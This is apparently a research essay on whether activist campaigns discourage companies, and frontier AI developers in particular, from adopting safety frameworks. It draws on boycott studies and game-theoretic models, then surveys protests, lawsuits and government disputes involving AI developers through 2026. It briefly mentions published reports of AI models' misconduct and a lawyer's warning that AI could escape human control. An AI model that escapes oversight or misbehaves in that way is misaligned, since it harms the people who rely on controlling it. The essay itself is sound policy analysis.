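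Real environmental management systems have benefits that the model leaves out, such as better internal control and compliance with the law. Still, Lyon and Maxwell cite a 2000 study by Delmas, who found that many American firms chose not to adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for these systems, because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. This is close to how people worry AI companies will respond to campaigns. An AI developer could similarly decide not to test a model for some danger so that it had no result to disclose. But the American firms may have feared regulators or lawsuits more than activists.

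The other evidence of companies doing less is even weaker. None of the large American firms in the 2015 study dropped a committee or a report, and the companies that cut their responsibility programmes after hedge funds invested were doing what the funds wanted.

### Policies that exist only on paper

Companies can satisfy critics without changing their practices if the critics see only their policies. *Voluntary Standards and Ceremonial Adoption* (2023) examines this in LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings. Ceremonial adoption means accepting a standard in principle without changing what one does. It lets participants benefit from association with the standard at a lower cost, but not every participant is likely to do it. The study attributes the difference to participants' strategic incentives and their ties to the audiences they want to impress.

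An American government programme for voluntary greenhouse gas reporting shows how far companies' reports can differ from their actual emissions. Lyon and Maxwell describe research by Kim and Lyon on electric utilities between 1995 and 2003. Participating utilities reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and utilities that stayed out of the programme reduced their emissions. The participants were following the rules, which let a company report its successful projects and leave out its total emissions. Joining the programme was therefore a misleading sign of responsibility.

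Neither case shows that criticism caused the empty adoption, and scrutiny could as easily prevent it. In the model, a higher penalty always reduces greenwash, even when it leads some companies to say nothing. Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) summarises research on companies that disclose many minor environmental measures and omit the important ones. The researchers identify scrutiny from civil society as a key influence on whether companies do this. The practical difference for a campaigner is between scrutinising what a company does and checking only whether it has a policy.

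### Companies that say more

Boycotts seem to make companies talk more about their good deeds. McDonnell and King studied 221 activist boycotts of publicly traded companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005, each reported by a national newspaper. They counted each company's press releases linking it to a good cause, such as disaster relief or education, in the six months before the boycott and the six months after. They then compared each company with one that had not faced the boycott but was similar in size, reputation and number of earlier announcements.

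The average boycotted company made 2.4 such announcements before the boycott and 3.4 after it. The comparison companies' average fell from 2.6 to about 2.4. Adjusted for each company's other press releases, McDonnell and King's estimates imply that a boycott raised the rate of announcements by a little over half. Each additional newspaper article about the boycott also raised the rate by about 12 percent.

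None of the press releases issued after a boycott mentioned it. They weren't longer than the earlier ones or more likely to report a donation. McDonnell and King argue that companies use them to dilute bad publicity without lending credence to the activists' complaint. The study shows that companies said more after boycotts, but not that they improved the conduct activists had objected to.

This may be why boycotts produced more announcements while the certification study found that firms kept quiet. A company under attack for polluting can safely announce a grant to a school, but announcing an environmental award would invite comparison with its pollution record. If AI developers behaved the same way, criticism of their safety testing would lead to more announcements about medicine and education and fewer about testing, and a count of all positive announcements would miss the change.

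The companies that most resembled virtuous, famous targets did hold back somewhat. Among companies that had already made many announcements, the more admired ones were less likely to respond with a burst of new ones. McDonnell and King think these companies felt their reputations already protected them. Fear of looking hypocritical would produce the same pattern, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

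Shareholder pressure has a more direct effect on disclosure. In *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks*, Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021) found that environmental activism by shareholders led companies to disclose more about the risks they faced from climate change. The effect was greater when institutional investors started the activism, and greatest when those institutions were long-term investors. According to Boston University, each environmental proposal increased a company's disclosure by about 4.6 percent on average. The effect is modest, since even very large companies typically receive only a few proposals on social issues in a decade.

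These shareholders pressed companies to be more open, and got some of what they wanted. The worry about AI campaigns concerns companies that were already open and are then criticized for what they revealed. A company could give in to demands for openness and still learn from such criticism to reveal less, so the finding is weak evidence against the worry.

Companies also disclose more after a disaster elsewhere in their industry. In 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The major oil companies then doubled, on average, the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues, according to a 1992 study by Patten that Lyon and Maxwell cite. Exxon had little choice, but the other companies expected more scrutiny even though they hadn't caused the spill.

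### Companies that see their peers attacked

Whether targeting a company deters others depends mostly on what those others learn from watching. Several studies have found that companies improve after activists target others in their industry. Reid and Toffel's *Responding to Public and Private Politics* (2009) examined which companies answered the Carbon Disclosure Project, an effort by institutional investors to get companies to reveal their emissions and climate strategies. Companies were more likely to answer if they, or others in their industry, had faced shareholder resolutions. The effect of resolutions against a company itself was stronger in environmentally sensitive industries such as oil and transport.

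Amer and Bonardi (2023), in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*, asked which companies respond when activists attack a peer. They expected such an attack to give managers reasons both to improve and to hold back. Improving could persuade activists to target another company, or earn goodwill that softens a later attack, but it could also make the company a more attractive target. They argue that laggards gain little from a first improvement because nobody believes it, while leaders already have as much goodwill as they can use and would only become more conspicuous. By this reasoning, companies in the middle have the most reason to improve.

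Starbucks is their example of a conspicuous leader. The human rights group Global Exchange campaigned for it to sell fair trade coffee. Deborah James, the group's fair trade director, said in 2002 that it chose Starbucks because the company presented itself as socially responsible and so could be exposed when it fell short. Starbucks' managers knew that giving in could mark the company as an easy target for other groups. This is unusually direct evidence that activists sometimes choose a company because of its claims to social responsibility, and that managers foresee the risk of conceding.

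To test the argument, Amer and Bonardi studied the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. They combined each company's environmental score (from 0 to 100) for 2001 to 2011 with a consumer group's records of boycott calls, campaign launches and critical reports. They then compared each company's score in the years after activists attacked a peer with the score expected from its own history, controlling for attacks on the company itself.

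Scores rose by about 1.7 points for each peer that activists had attacked two years earlier. When Amer and Bonardi recorded only whether activists had attacked any peer, the estimate was similar in size but could easily have been due to chance. They then divided the companies into thirds by environmental rank within their industry.

| Rank within industry | Change in score two years after an attack on a peer | Standard error |
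|---|---|---|
| Top third | −0.05 | 1.90 |
| Middle third | +5.80 | 1.97 |
| Bottom third | +1.04 | 2.24 |

Only the middle third clearly improved. Its difference from the top third is reasonably secure, at about 2.1 times the standard error, but its difference from the bottom third is less certain, at about 1.6 times. The bottom third contained only 50 companies, and its estimate was higher a year later, at about 4 points, so these companies may respond late or too unevenly for the data to show.

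The leaders did not get worse on average, which counts against the idea that criticism makes responsible companies abandon their efforts. But the estimate is imprecise, and is consistent with a fall or rise of almost four points. Leaders may also have had less room to improve because the scale stops at 100. Activists attacked companies in the top third about four times as often as those in the bottom third, but this comparison does not adjust for company size, and companies with higher scores also tended to have higher sales in these data.

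McDonnell and King collected a little evidence on whether companies publicize fewer good deeds after a peer is boycotted. For 50 of the boycotted companies, they found the company closest in size in the same industry, though these matches tended to be smaller and less admired. The matched companies averaged 2.10 announcements of good deeds before the boycott and 1.86 after it. This fall of 0.24 was about the same as among the main comparison companies, most of which presumably had less reason to feel threatened. Seeing a peer boycotted did not noticeably reduce the matched companies' announcements, although a sample of 50 over six months could not reveal a small effect.

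### A test that would settle the matter

The decisive question is whether companies that see activists punish an adopter become slower to adopt than similar companies that do not. To test this, researchers could start with companies that have not yet adopted a particular structure and identify campaigns that attacked an adopter over it, for example by accusing it of breaking its own published policy. They could then compare how many companies that saw the attacks, and how many that did not, adopted the structure over the next few years.

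The test needs three groups of bystander firms. Let *A* be the share that adopt after seeing activists attack an adopter, *L* the share that adopt after seeing them attack a laggard, and *N* the share that adopt after seeing neither. Campaigns against adopters deter adoption if *A* is lower than *N*. If *A* is higher than *N* but lower than *L*, these campaigns encourage adoption, but less than campaigns against laggards do. Comparing only *A* with *L* would make this weaker encouragement look like deterrence.

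The comparison is difficult because activists do not choose industries at random. They may target an industry when an issue is already in the news and a law seems likely, and companies may adopt safety structures for those reasons. Researchers would need to check that the groups being compared were adopting the structures at similar rates before the campaign. They would also need to examine companies' internal practices, because a company that was not targeted might adopt a structure secretly or in name only.

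The sample would have to be large because first reports are rare. In the 2015 study of American firms, at least 77 companies issued one over about 5,100 yearly observations, or roughly 1.5 percent a year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1.5 to 1 percent, a study would need about 7,700 yearly observations in each group. There are far too few frontier AI developers for such a test, so the evidence would have to come from other industries. An experiment could be a cheaper way to start. Researchers could tell managers about a rival's experience, vary whether activists had attacked the rival over its own policy, and ask the managers what they would do.

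None of the studies described here is that test, but Amer and Bonardi's comes closest. They checked whether the improvement among bystanders depended on the attacked company's environmental rank, and report in a note that it appeared regardless. If attacks on leaders scared other companies off, the improvement should have disappeared when the target was a leader. They give no figures, so the improvement could have been smaller when the target was a leader. A high environmental score is also different from a committee or a published policy, and their records do not separate leaders attacked for breaking their own promises from leaders attacked for something else. With those reservations, the result suggests that attacking a leader encourages more improvement among its peers than it deters.

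## Calculating when adoption still pays a company

A company can attract more campaigns by adopting a safety structure and still lose less to them overall. Amer and Bonardi argue that the goodwill it earns may reduce the damage from each campaign.

The figures in this example are invented. A developer without a safety structure has a 20 percent chance each year of facing a campaign that costs it $60 million, so its expected loss is $12 million a year. With a structure, the chance rises to 35 percent, but a campaign costs only $30 million because the developer has a record to point to and staff who can answer the accusation. Its expected loss falls by $1.5 million, to $10.5 million a year, even though it can expect 75 percent more campaigns. At $30 million a campaign, adoption would increase its expected loss only if the chance rose above 40 percent.

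But a campaign about a broken promise could do as much damage as one about having no policy at all. If each campaign still cost the adopter $60 million, its expected loss would be $21 million and its adoption penalty would be $9 million a year.

A structure also costs money to run and has benefits unrelated to campaigns. Suppose it costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 3 percent to 1 percent, an expected saving of $10 million a year. The table shows the yearly gain from adopting, in millions of dollars.

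| | No campaigns | Campaigns cost adopters $30 million | Campaigns cost adopters $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident losses avoided | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Running the structure | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Change in campaign losses | 0 | +1.5 | −9 |
| Gain from adopting | +5 | +6.5 | −4 |

Campaigns deter this developer only if the penalty exceeds the $5 million the structure would earn without campaigns. If the structure prevented no accidents, the developer would refuse it in all three cases, so campaigns would not be the reason.

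The data on large American firms suggested that a company that moved from neutral to receptive might face one more boycott every twenty years. At $30 million per boycott, that adds $1.5 million a year in costs, which would not change the decision here. But the $30 million figure is invented, and a manager may not think in averages. A manager who fears a ruinous year should like the structure because it removes the $60 million campaign, while one who gets blamed for any campaign, whatever its size, will mainly notice that the chance of one has risen from 20 to 35 percent.

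### What the activist demands and threatens

The example treats the chance and cost of a campaign as given, but activists choose which firms to target and how hard to push. Baron and Diermeier (2007) modelled that choice in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*. In their model, the activist demands an improvement *d*, promises a reward *r* and threatens a harm *h*. The firm is responsive with probability *p*, meaning that it gives in if that costs no more than refusing. An unresponsive firm refuses whatever the activist offers. The activist knows *p* but not which kind of firm it is facing.

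For simplicity, assume each unit of improvement is worth 1 to the activist and costs the firm 1. Providing the reward costs the activist *r*² and inflicting the harm costs it *h*², so large rewards and threats are disproportionately expensive.

A responsive firm that gives in pays *d* and receives *r*. If it refuses, it loses *h*. It therefore gives in as long as *d* is no larger than *r* + *h*, and the activist demands exactly that much. The activist's expected gain is

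*p*(*r* + *h* − *r*²) − (1 − *p*)*h*².

Both the benefit and the cost of the activist's reward arise only when the firm gives in. The probability *p* therefore multiplies both and does not affect the best reward, which is always 0.5.

The threat is different because it works when the firm gives in, but the activist has to carry it out only when the firm refuses. Its expected cost therefore falls as the firm becomes more likely to give in. As *h* rises, the expected benefit grows at rate *p* and the expected cost at rate 2(1 − *p*)*h*. The two rates are equal when *h* = *p*/(2(1 − *p*)).

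| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward promised | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm threatened | 0.5 | 2 |
| Improvement demanded | 1 | 2.5 |
| Activist's expected gain | 0.25 | 1 |

A responsive firm loses *h* whether or not it gives in. If it gives in, it loses *d* and gets back *r*, for a net loss of *h*. Being seen as more responsive therefore quadruples its loss, from 0.5 to 2. It also makes the firm a better target, since the activist expects to gain four times as much.

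The general formulas behave the same way. Let *γ* be the value of a unit of improvement to the activist and *η* its cost to the firm, and let a reward *r* and a harm *h* cost the activist *αr*² and *βh*². The best reward is *γ*/(2*ηα*), the best threat is *pγ*/(2*ηβ*(1 − *p*)), and the improvement demanded is (*r* + *h*)/*η*. If the internet has made it cheaper to damage a company's reputation, *β* has fallen, and campaigns should demand more and rely more on threats.

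The firm's existing conduct does not appear in any of these formulas. If a firm has better practices, the activist's threat and the extra improvement demanded, *d*, stay the same, so the firm faces a higher final standard. If each further improvement costs the firm more than the last, a given threat secures less improvement from a firm that has already made the easy changes, which makes it a worse target. In this model, adopting a structure brings harsher campaigns only if it makes the firm look more likely to give in. That is possible, since McDonnell and colleagues found that companies became more receptive than matched companies after adopting.

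The figures for very responsive firms are probably too high. At *p* = 0.8, the activist would lose 4 by carrying out the threat, four times what it expected to gain from the whole campaign. Baron and Diermeier also considered an activist that campaigns repeatedly and needs firms to believe its threats. They found that the activist is tempted not to follow through when a firm is very likely to give in, so such firms face milder pressure than the one-off model predicts.

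### Why a firm may want to look tough

A responsive (soft) firm that can pass for a stubborn (hard) one faces a much smaller threat. Suppose that half of all firms are soft and give in with probability *p* = 0.8, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.5. If half of the soft firms pretend to be hard, a third of the firms that look hard are really soft. The activist will then put the chance that a hard-looking firm gives in at 0.6 and threaten it with a harm of 0.75. A soft firm that pretends successfully faces that harm instead of 2, while the hard firms face 0.75 instead of 0.5 because of the pretenders. Even if every soft firm pretended, the threat would rise only to about 0.93.

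An AI developer could act tough without closing its safety team, by refusing to meet campaigners or by fighting every complaint in public. It would have a reason to avoid a safety structure only if campaigners took the structure as a sign of softness, and they might infer very little from one that the developer clearly built for its own engineering reasons.

The American data also give reason to doubt that resisting activists helps a company, since resistant firms faced more challenges than receptive ones. The resistant firms were also larger, but a reputation for fighting did not obviously keep activists away.

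### Improving before a campaign

A firm may be able to prevent a campaign by improving first. If the activist can promise to stop, it will accept any improvement it values at least as much as the campaign. At *p* = 0.5 the campaign is worth 0.25 to the activist, so it accepts an improvement of 0.25 or more. The firm expects to lose 0.5 in a campaign, so it is willing to improve by up to 0.5. Any improvement between 0.25 and 0.5 leaves both at least as well off as a campaign would.

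At *p* = 0.8, the range is 1 to 2. The more responsive firm can still prevent a campaign, but doing so costs four times as much. Baron reached a similar conclusion in the 2016 model, where campaigns against softer firms are more attractive and so cost more to prevent. Some of those firms choose to risk a campaign, though they may still improve a little to make it less likely to succeed.

A range exists only if harming the firm costs the activist little enough compared with rewarding it. If harm cost four times as much as reward, then at *p* = 0.5 the activist would threaten harm of only 0.125 and still promise a reward of 0.5. The firm would do better to wait for the campaign and collect the reward.

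This result depends on the activist's promise not to campaign against a firm that has improved. Suppose that the firm improves by 0.25 and the activist is free to campaign anyway. The activist's expected gain from a campaign is still 0.25, because the firm's starting point does not affect it. The activist therefore demands a further improvement of 1 and threatens a harm of 0.5. The firm loses 0.75 in total, when it could have waited and lost 0.5. This is a hold-up problem, and no early improvement is large enough to prevent it. A manager who foresees this does nothing.

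Firms also have a reason to fight when an activist can't promise to limit its demands. In a version of the model where the firm can contest the campaign, Baron and Diermeier found that a target fights if it expects the activist to demand as much as it can after winning. If the activist can commit not to do that, a responsive firm concedes immediately.

The hold-up problem is this severe only because the activist values every improvement equally and can start a campaign for free. Suppose instead that starting a campaign costs 0.1, and that once the firm has improved by 0.25, the activist values further improvement half as much. A second campaign would then be worth only about 0.06 to the activist, less than it costs, so the activist would not start one. Baron's 2016 model works on the same principle, and some firms in it improve until campaigning against them is no longer worthwhile.

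Activists also have their own reasons for restraint. In *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron 2014), an activist moderates its demand to get the firm to improve more in advance.

### Several firms trying not to be chosen

Firms may also improve without any promise if doing so sends the activist to another firm. Suppose two identical firms would each lose 0.5 in a campaign, and the activist can run only one campaign, against whichever firm has improved less. If one firm improves by 0.1, the other has a reason to improve slightly more, and they keep overtaking each other until improving costs a firm about as much as a campaign would.

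Baron and Diermeier compare this race to an auction for the chance to avoid a campaign, in which the winner has to do only as much as the runner-up was willing to. The total improvement is larger than the activist would get by targeting a single firm. Unlike a losing bidder, however, a company that has hired a safety team and is attacked anyway cannot recover what it spent, so a company that expects to lose may decide not to enter the race.

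The race to improve also depends on activists preferring to target the firm that has done less. If they instead target the firm that seems most likely to give in, and improving makes a firm look that way, each firm will want to stay just behind the others, and competition will push standards down.

The online experiment in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* gives a little evidence on this. Participants played the roles of two activist groups and two firms whose technology threatened internet privacy. One firm already had a basic privacy policy, and the other had none. The firms bid for a partnership with the cooperative group by offering stronger privacy protection, and the confrontational group attacked whichever firm lost. Firms offered more protection when the threatened harm was greater, as they would in a race.

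Protection was cheaper for a firm with a policy. When participants playing the cooperative group chose between random offers that were equal on average, 69 percent picked the firm with the policy. In simulated games that combined the participants' choices, that firm offered slightly less than its rival and still won about two-thirds of the time. Participants playing the confrontational group budgeted $12 to $13 for a campaign against the firm with the policy and $20 to $21 for one against its rival.

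The firm in the game had not broken its policy, however, and the policy had cost it nothing.

A race is expensive for the firms in it, which gives them a reason to agree on a common standard instead. After the Rainforest Action Network targeted Citigroup for financing projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples, Citigroup and three other banks established the Equator Principles, a set of standards for such projects. A decade later, 80 banks in 34 countries followed them. With a common standard, no bank has to improve alone, but the standard may be lower than the one a race would have produced.

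### Why an activist might prefer the better firm

In Baron and Diermeier's model, the activist wants the firm to give in. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2014), in *Private Politics and Public Interest*, modelled an activist that damages the firm's reputation without making a specific demand, because a firm with a damaged reputation works harder to repair it.

The mechanism depends on how much a firm gains from a better reputation. In the model, each step up is worth less than the one before. Suppose a firm would gain $20 million from its next step up but, if it fell a step, would gain $40 million from climbing back. In the model's later stage, a firm's effort to reduce the harm it causes is proportional to the value of the next step up, so this firm would put in twice as much effort after a fall as it would have otherwise. The threat of a fall also makes the firm work harder beforehand to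 protect its reputation.

The campaign lowers the firm's profits but raises its efforts. A company can therefore be right that activists are costing it money even when the campaign doesn't discourage good conduct. The worry about AI campaigns would apply only if that cost reduced effort.

The activist also campaigns less intensely when it expects the firm to do more. Abito and colleagues note that this agrees with a 2009 study by Lenox and Eesley, who found that environmental activists tended to target firms with higher greenhouse gas emissions.

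Two conditions change the result. First, if each gain in reputation is worth more than the last, as it might be for a young company trying to become known, damaging the firm's reputation would reduce its effort, so the activist would rather help the firm. Second, in a longer version of the model, confrontation can make a firm's reputation collapse, and the firm may then have so little to gain from improving that it does less. Diermeier, Abito and Besanko (2016), in *Corporate Reputational Dynamics, Private Regulation, and Activist Pressure*, also found that activists that rely on confrontation are more likely to target patient firms whose brands depend on good citizenship. A developer that had built its brand on safety would fit that description.

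In *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition*, the three economists then gave the activist a choice of two firms. If the firms are in different industries, the activist tends to choose the one with the weaker reputation or the one that cares more about its reputation. This would explain why activists sometimes target a famous shop instead of the obscure supplier causing the harm.

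If the firms are in the same industry, the activist's choice of target depends on how closely they compete. If their products differ enough that they compete only weakly, the activist tends to target the firm already inclined to do more, such as the market leader or the more patient firm. If their products are nearly identical, as with commodities, it targets the firm inclined to do less. So activists who care only about results may sometimes target the better firm because it will respond more.

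However, a patient firm would attract the activist even before it set up a committee or published anything, and refusing to do either would not make it less patient.

### A few AI developers and many critics

Most of these models assume a single activist, or more firms than activists. In frontier AI, critics outnumber firms. The Future of Life Institute's index grades only nine developers, and advocacy groups, investors, journalists and former employees can all criticise any of them.

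In Baron's 2016 model, firms have some protection because activists cannot target everyone they threaten. A handful of prominent AI developers have little of that protection, which could make improving in advance more worthwhile for them. In the worked example, the smallest improvement the activist will accept costs half as much as the threatened harm, whatever the value of *p*. A firm that must decide before knowing whether it will be targeted should therefore improve if it thinks the chance of being targeted is above 50 percent. If improving does prevent the campaign, an obscure clothing company might still reasonably risk waiting, but a leading AI developer probably should not.

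That condition is hard to meet when a developer has many critics. If the developer reaches an understanding with ten independent groups, and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping to it, the chance that all ten do is about 35 percent. Even a group that can credibly promise to stop cannot promise on behalf of the other nine.

Abito and colleagues expect several activists to apply less total pressure than one would, because each can leave the work to the others. That is plausible for groups that want the same thing and don't care which of them achieves it. It is less plausible for AI critics, whose goals may differ. If one group wants published test results, another wants outside testers, and a third wants the developer to stop building larger models, the first group's success does nothing for the third.

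A group that wants development to stop gives a company little reason to avoid adopting safety structures, because it would campaign against a developer of frontier models with or without a safety team. The critics who matter to the decision are those who would leave a developer alone if it had published nothing.

The hold-up problem applies more to AI than to many older industries. Once a factory has installed a filter, it has mostly dealt with the smoke, and activists gain less by making further demands. But a safety framework written for this year's models may be inadequate for next year's, so the value of further improvement does not reliably fall. Campaigners may return with a larger demand in good faith, which can look the same as opportunism to a manager deciding whether to publish a detailed framework.

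The race to avoid being chosen fits less well, because it requires that an attack on one developer spare another. With this many critics and so few developers, several developers can be under attack at once. A single group with a small staff still has to choose a target, so it could start a race over its own issue by announcing in advance that it will target whichever developer does least. Without such a rule, developers have to guess whether critics will target the developer with the worst conduct or the one easiest to win against.

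It is also unclear which prediction about rivalry applies. Business customers can often send the same task to several developers' models and switch if one becomes cheaper. This resembles a commodity market, in which campaigns would likely target the firm doing less. Consumers used to one assistant switch less easily, and some customers choose a developer for its reputation. Under those conditions, campaigns would likely target the firm inclined to do more. A developer that sells to both groups could be the preferred target in one market but not the other.

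California's law also changes the calculation, because a large developer there must write a framework anyway and only has to decide how much to promise. For each extra commitment, it must weigh the accidents prevented and the customers reassured against the campaign it would face if it fell short. Publishing a threshold it is confident of meeting carries little risk. Promising a date for finishing a test that nobody yet knows how to run is much riskier, and a developer could leave out the date while still working on the test.

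## Checking the pattern among frontier AI developers

Research on shoe makers, oil companies and banks can only suggest how AI developers respond to campaigns. The developers' history is short, but critics used protests, hunger strikes, boycotts, open letters and lawsuits against them between 2023 and December 2026. In 2026, Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise and OpenAI began publishing reports of its models' misconduct.

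OpenAI has faced the most pressure, although Anthropic was the first to publish a safety framework. Anthropic has had plenty of critics too, but many thought it was too cautious.

### Two kinds of critic

Some critics want a developer to be more careful, or to answer for harm its models caused. Others penalise a developer for its safety positions, for example by urging customers to leave a company that supports regulation. Either kind of pressure can make caution look bad for the company to a manager. But safety campaigners can't remove the second kind by choosing different targets, because the people who think the company is too cautious will carry on.

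One event can attract both kinds of criticism. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics accused the signatories of trying to capture their regulators and of being naive about China. Critics also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Someone who wants more caution could make that last complaint.

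Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is harder to classify. Musk helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI. He sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. The advocacy group Public Citizen cited the suit as evidence when it urged California to investigate (Public Citizen, *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*). OpenAI later asked the same state to investigate Musk (Russell, *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*). A competitor has reasons to sue whether or not OpenAI has a safety team, so the case is weak evidence of how activists choose targets.

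### Structures and pressure from 2023 to 2026

The table lists six developers' main safety structures and the most prominent pressure on each developer. It leaves out copyright suits, which have little to do with safety, and letters addressed to the whole industry.

| | Safety structures | Pressure for more care, or over harm | Pressure against safety positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Long-term safety team, July 2023 to May 2024; framework, December 2023; agreement with California requiring a committee to review each model, 2025; public misconduct reports, September 2026 | Office protest, February 2024; Musk's lawsuit, from 2024; staff open letter, June 2024; consumer boycott, early 2026; Florida's lawsuit, June 2026, and other states' suits; Midas Project complaint, September 2026; California's lawsuit, November 2026 | Antitrust lawsuit, September 2026 |
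| Anthropic | Framework, September 2023; trust that appoints some directors, 2023; risk reports added and pause commitment dropped, February 2026 | Hunger strike, September 2025; accusations of a broken promise, February 2026 | Boycott calls, 2024; Pentagon blacklisting, February 2026; dispute over open models, July 2026; antitrust lawsuit, September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Framework, May 2024 | Staff open letter, June 2024; office protest, June 2025; British lawmakers' open letter, August 2025; hunger strike, September 2025 | Antitrust lawsuit against Google, September 2026 |
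| Meta | Framework, February 2025 | Office protest over open models, September 2023 | None prominent |
| xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026) | Draft framework, February 2025; full version, August 2025 | Threatened lawsuit over air pollution, June 2025; lawsuits over sexualised images, January 2026 | Antitrust lawsuit, September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No published framework | None prominent | None prominent |

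This is a list of well-known events, so it over-represents those that English-language newspapers cover. A hunger strike in San Francisco gets more attention than a complaint in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters. The events also vary widely in weight, since a state's lawsuit can threaten a company in ways that an afternoon's picket cannot.

Companies kept adopting safety frameworks while the early adopters were under criticism. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's. Campaigns did not stop adoption, but governments were also pushing for it. Meta's framework and xAI's draft appeared in February 2025, the deadline companies had accepted at a 2024 government summit in Seoul.

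OpenAI gave up one structure, which no company in the 2015 study of large American firms had done. It dissolved its long-term safety team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that safety had lost out to new products. His complaint points to competition for money and attention inside the company. Closing the team brought OpenAI more criticism.

### What the most targeted developers have in common

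Most of the protests for more caution took place at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were also the first three companies to publish frameworks. An adoption penalty would produce this pattern, but so could chance, because there are only six companies. Protesters picking three of the six at random would choose exactly those three one time in 20.

Some of the pressure on AI developers also came before they built safety structures, as it did among large American firms. In March 2023, before anyone had published a safety framework, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In September 2023, protesters went to Meta's San Francisco office to object to the company's release of models that anyone could download and modify. Meta did not have a safety framework until more than a year later.

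Capability explains the choice of those three developers at least as well. People who fear very powerful AI have an obvious reason to protest at the companies building the most powerful systems. The hunger strikers outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2025 wanted the companies to stop racing towards more capable AI, with or without a safety framework.

Company size explains less of the pattern. Google and Meta are far larger businesses than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet Meta's AI work has attracted fewer safety protests than that of either smaller company. For lawsuits, the number of users a product has matters more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. The states would have had fewer cases to bring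 if ChatGPT had few users.

Critics mainly use companies' public promises to argue against a target they have already chosen. In June 2025, protesters at Google DeepMind's London office accused the company of breaking a pledge from the Seoul summit by releasing a model before publishing a full safety report. Sixty British lawmakers made the same accusation two months later. Musk and Public Citizen held OpenAI to the mission it announced at its founding in 2015, long before any safety framework existed, while the Midas Project held it to its current safety framework.

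However, a company that promises less may still be targeted. xAI has faced legal action over pollution from the turbines powering its data centre and over images made with its chatbot, and neither complaint depended on a broken safety promise. Promises probably give critics more accusations to make against a developer they already want to confront. They may occasionally also determine which developer critics confront, since the Google protest would have had no subject without the pledge.

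DeepSeek is the only developer that seems to fit the complaint that campaigns miss the companies doing the least about safety. It has no published framework and has faced no prominent safety campaign. But the lack of a campaign may have nothing to do with the missing framework, because campaigners in London and San Francisco have no DeepSeek office to protest outside, and organising a protest in China is dangerous. DeepSeek has also faced some outside pressure, as several governments restricted its app in 2025, mostly over data security.

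### Penalties for being too cautious

Anthropic is the best example of a developer penalised for its safety positions. In 2024 it gave qualified support to SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of large models. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned that Anthropic's business customers were paying attention to its policy staff. From the New World's *E/acc Cancel Culture?* endorsed the warning and named Anthropic as a suitable target for a boycott or ostracism. Safety advocates also criticised the company, for having lobbied to weaken the bill.

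The boycott calls did no visible damage to Anthropic's business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, ahead of OpenAI, and that business customers were still paying premium prices. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the critics, but a manager who saw those figures would hardly conclude that supporting regulation ruins a developer.

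The US government could do more damage. According to Axios, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over whether the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some consumers rallied to the company, but it had lost standing with a very large customer. Although a contracting decision is not a campaign in the sense used here, the loss is just as real to a manager deciding whether to refuse a customer on safety grounds.

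In a second dispute, the government penalised Anthropic for being too relaxed about a security vulnerability. The White House flagged the vulnerability in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Export controls then forced two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks. Counting every dispute with the government as a punishment for caution would therefore exaggerate the pattern.

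Other technology companies also turned against Anthropic. In July 2026 it was the only frontier developer that declined to sign an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which users can download and modify. Amodei said Anthropic had never called for a ban on them. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* accused the company of using safety as an excuse to keep its technology from competitors. Critics who want more safety sometimes make a similar accusation of self-interest, but this critic wanted fewer restrictions.

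Anthropic could have kept every structure in the table and avoided most of the trouble by accepting the Pentagon's terms and keeping out of debates over the law, since none of these disputes was about having a framework or a safety team. The penalty therefore gives a developer a reason to stay quiet about policy and turn away fewer customers, but little reason to stop testing models.

The antitrust suit of September 2026 penalised a different safety position, public support for a slowdown. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging developers to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued six days later. They argued that an agreement among rivals to slow down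 would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

Huamani notes that the plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer warned that AI could escape human control and kill everyone if private companies were left to settle safety among themselves. The suit mainly discourages developers from acting together. A developer that delays its own model without an agreement is much less exposed to this legal argument, but has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

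### Anthropic drops a promise and later delays a model

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy included an unusually demanding commitment to pause training of more powerful models if the company could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time (quoted in PC Gamer). Version 3.0 removed this commitment in February 2026.

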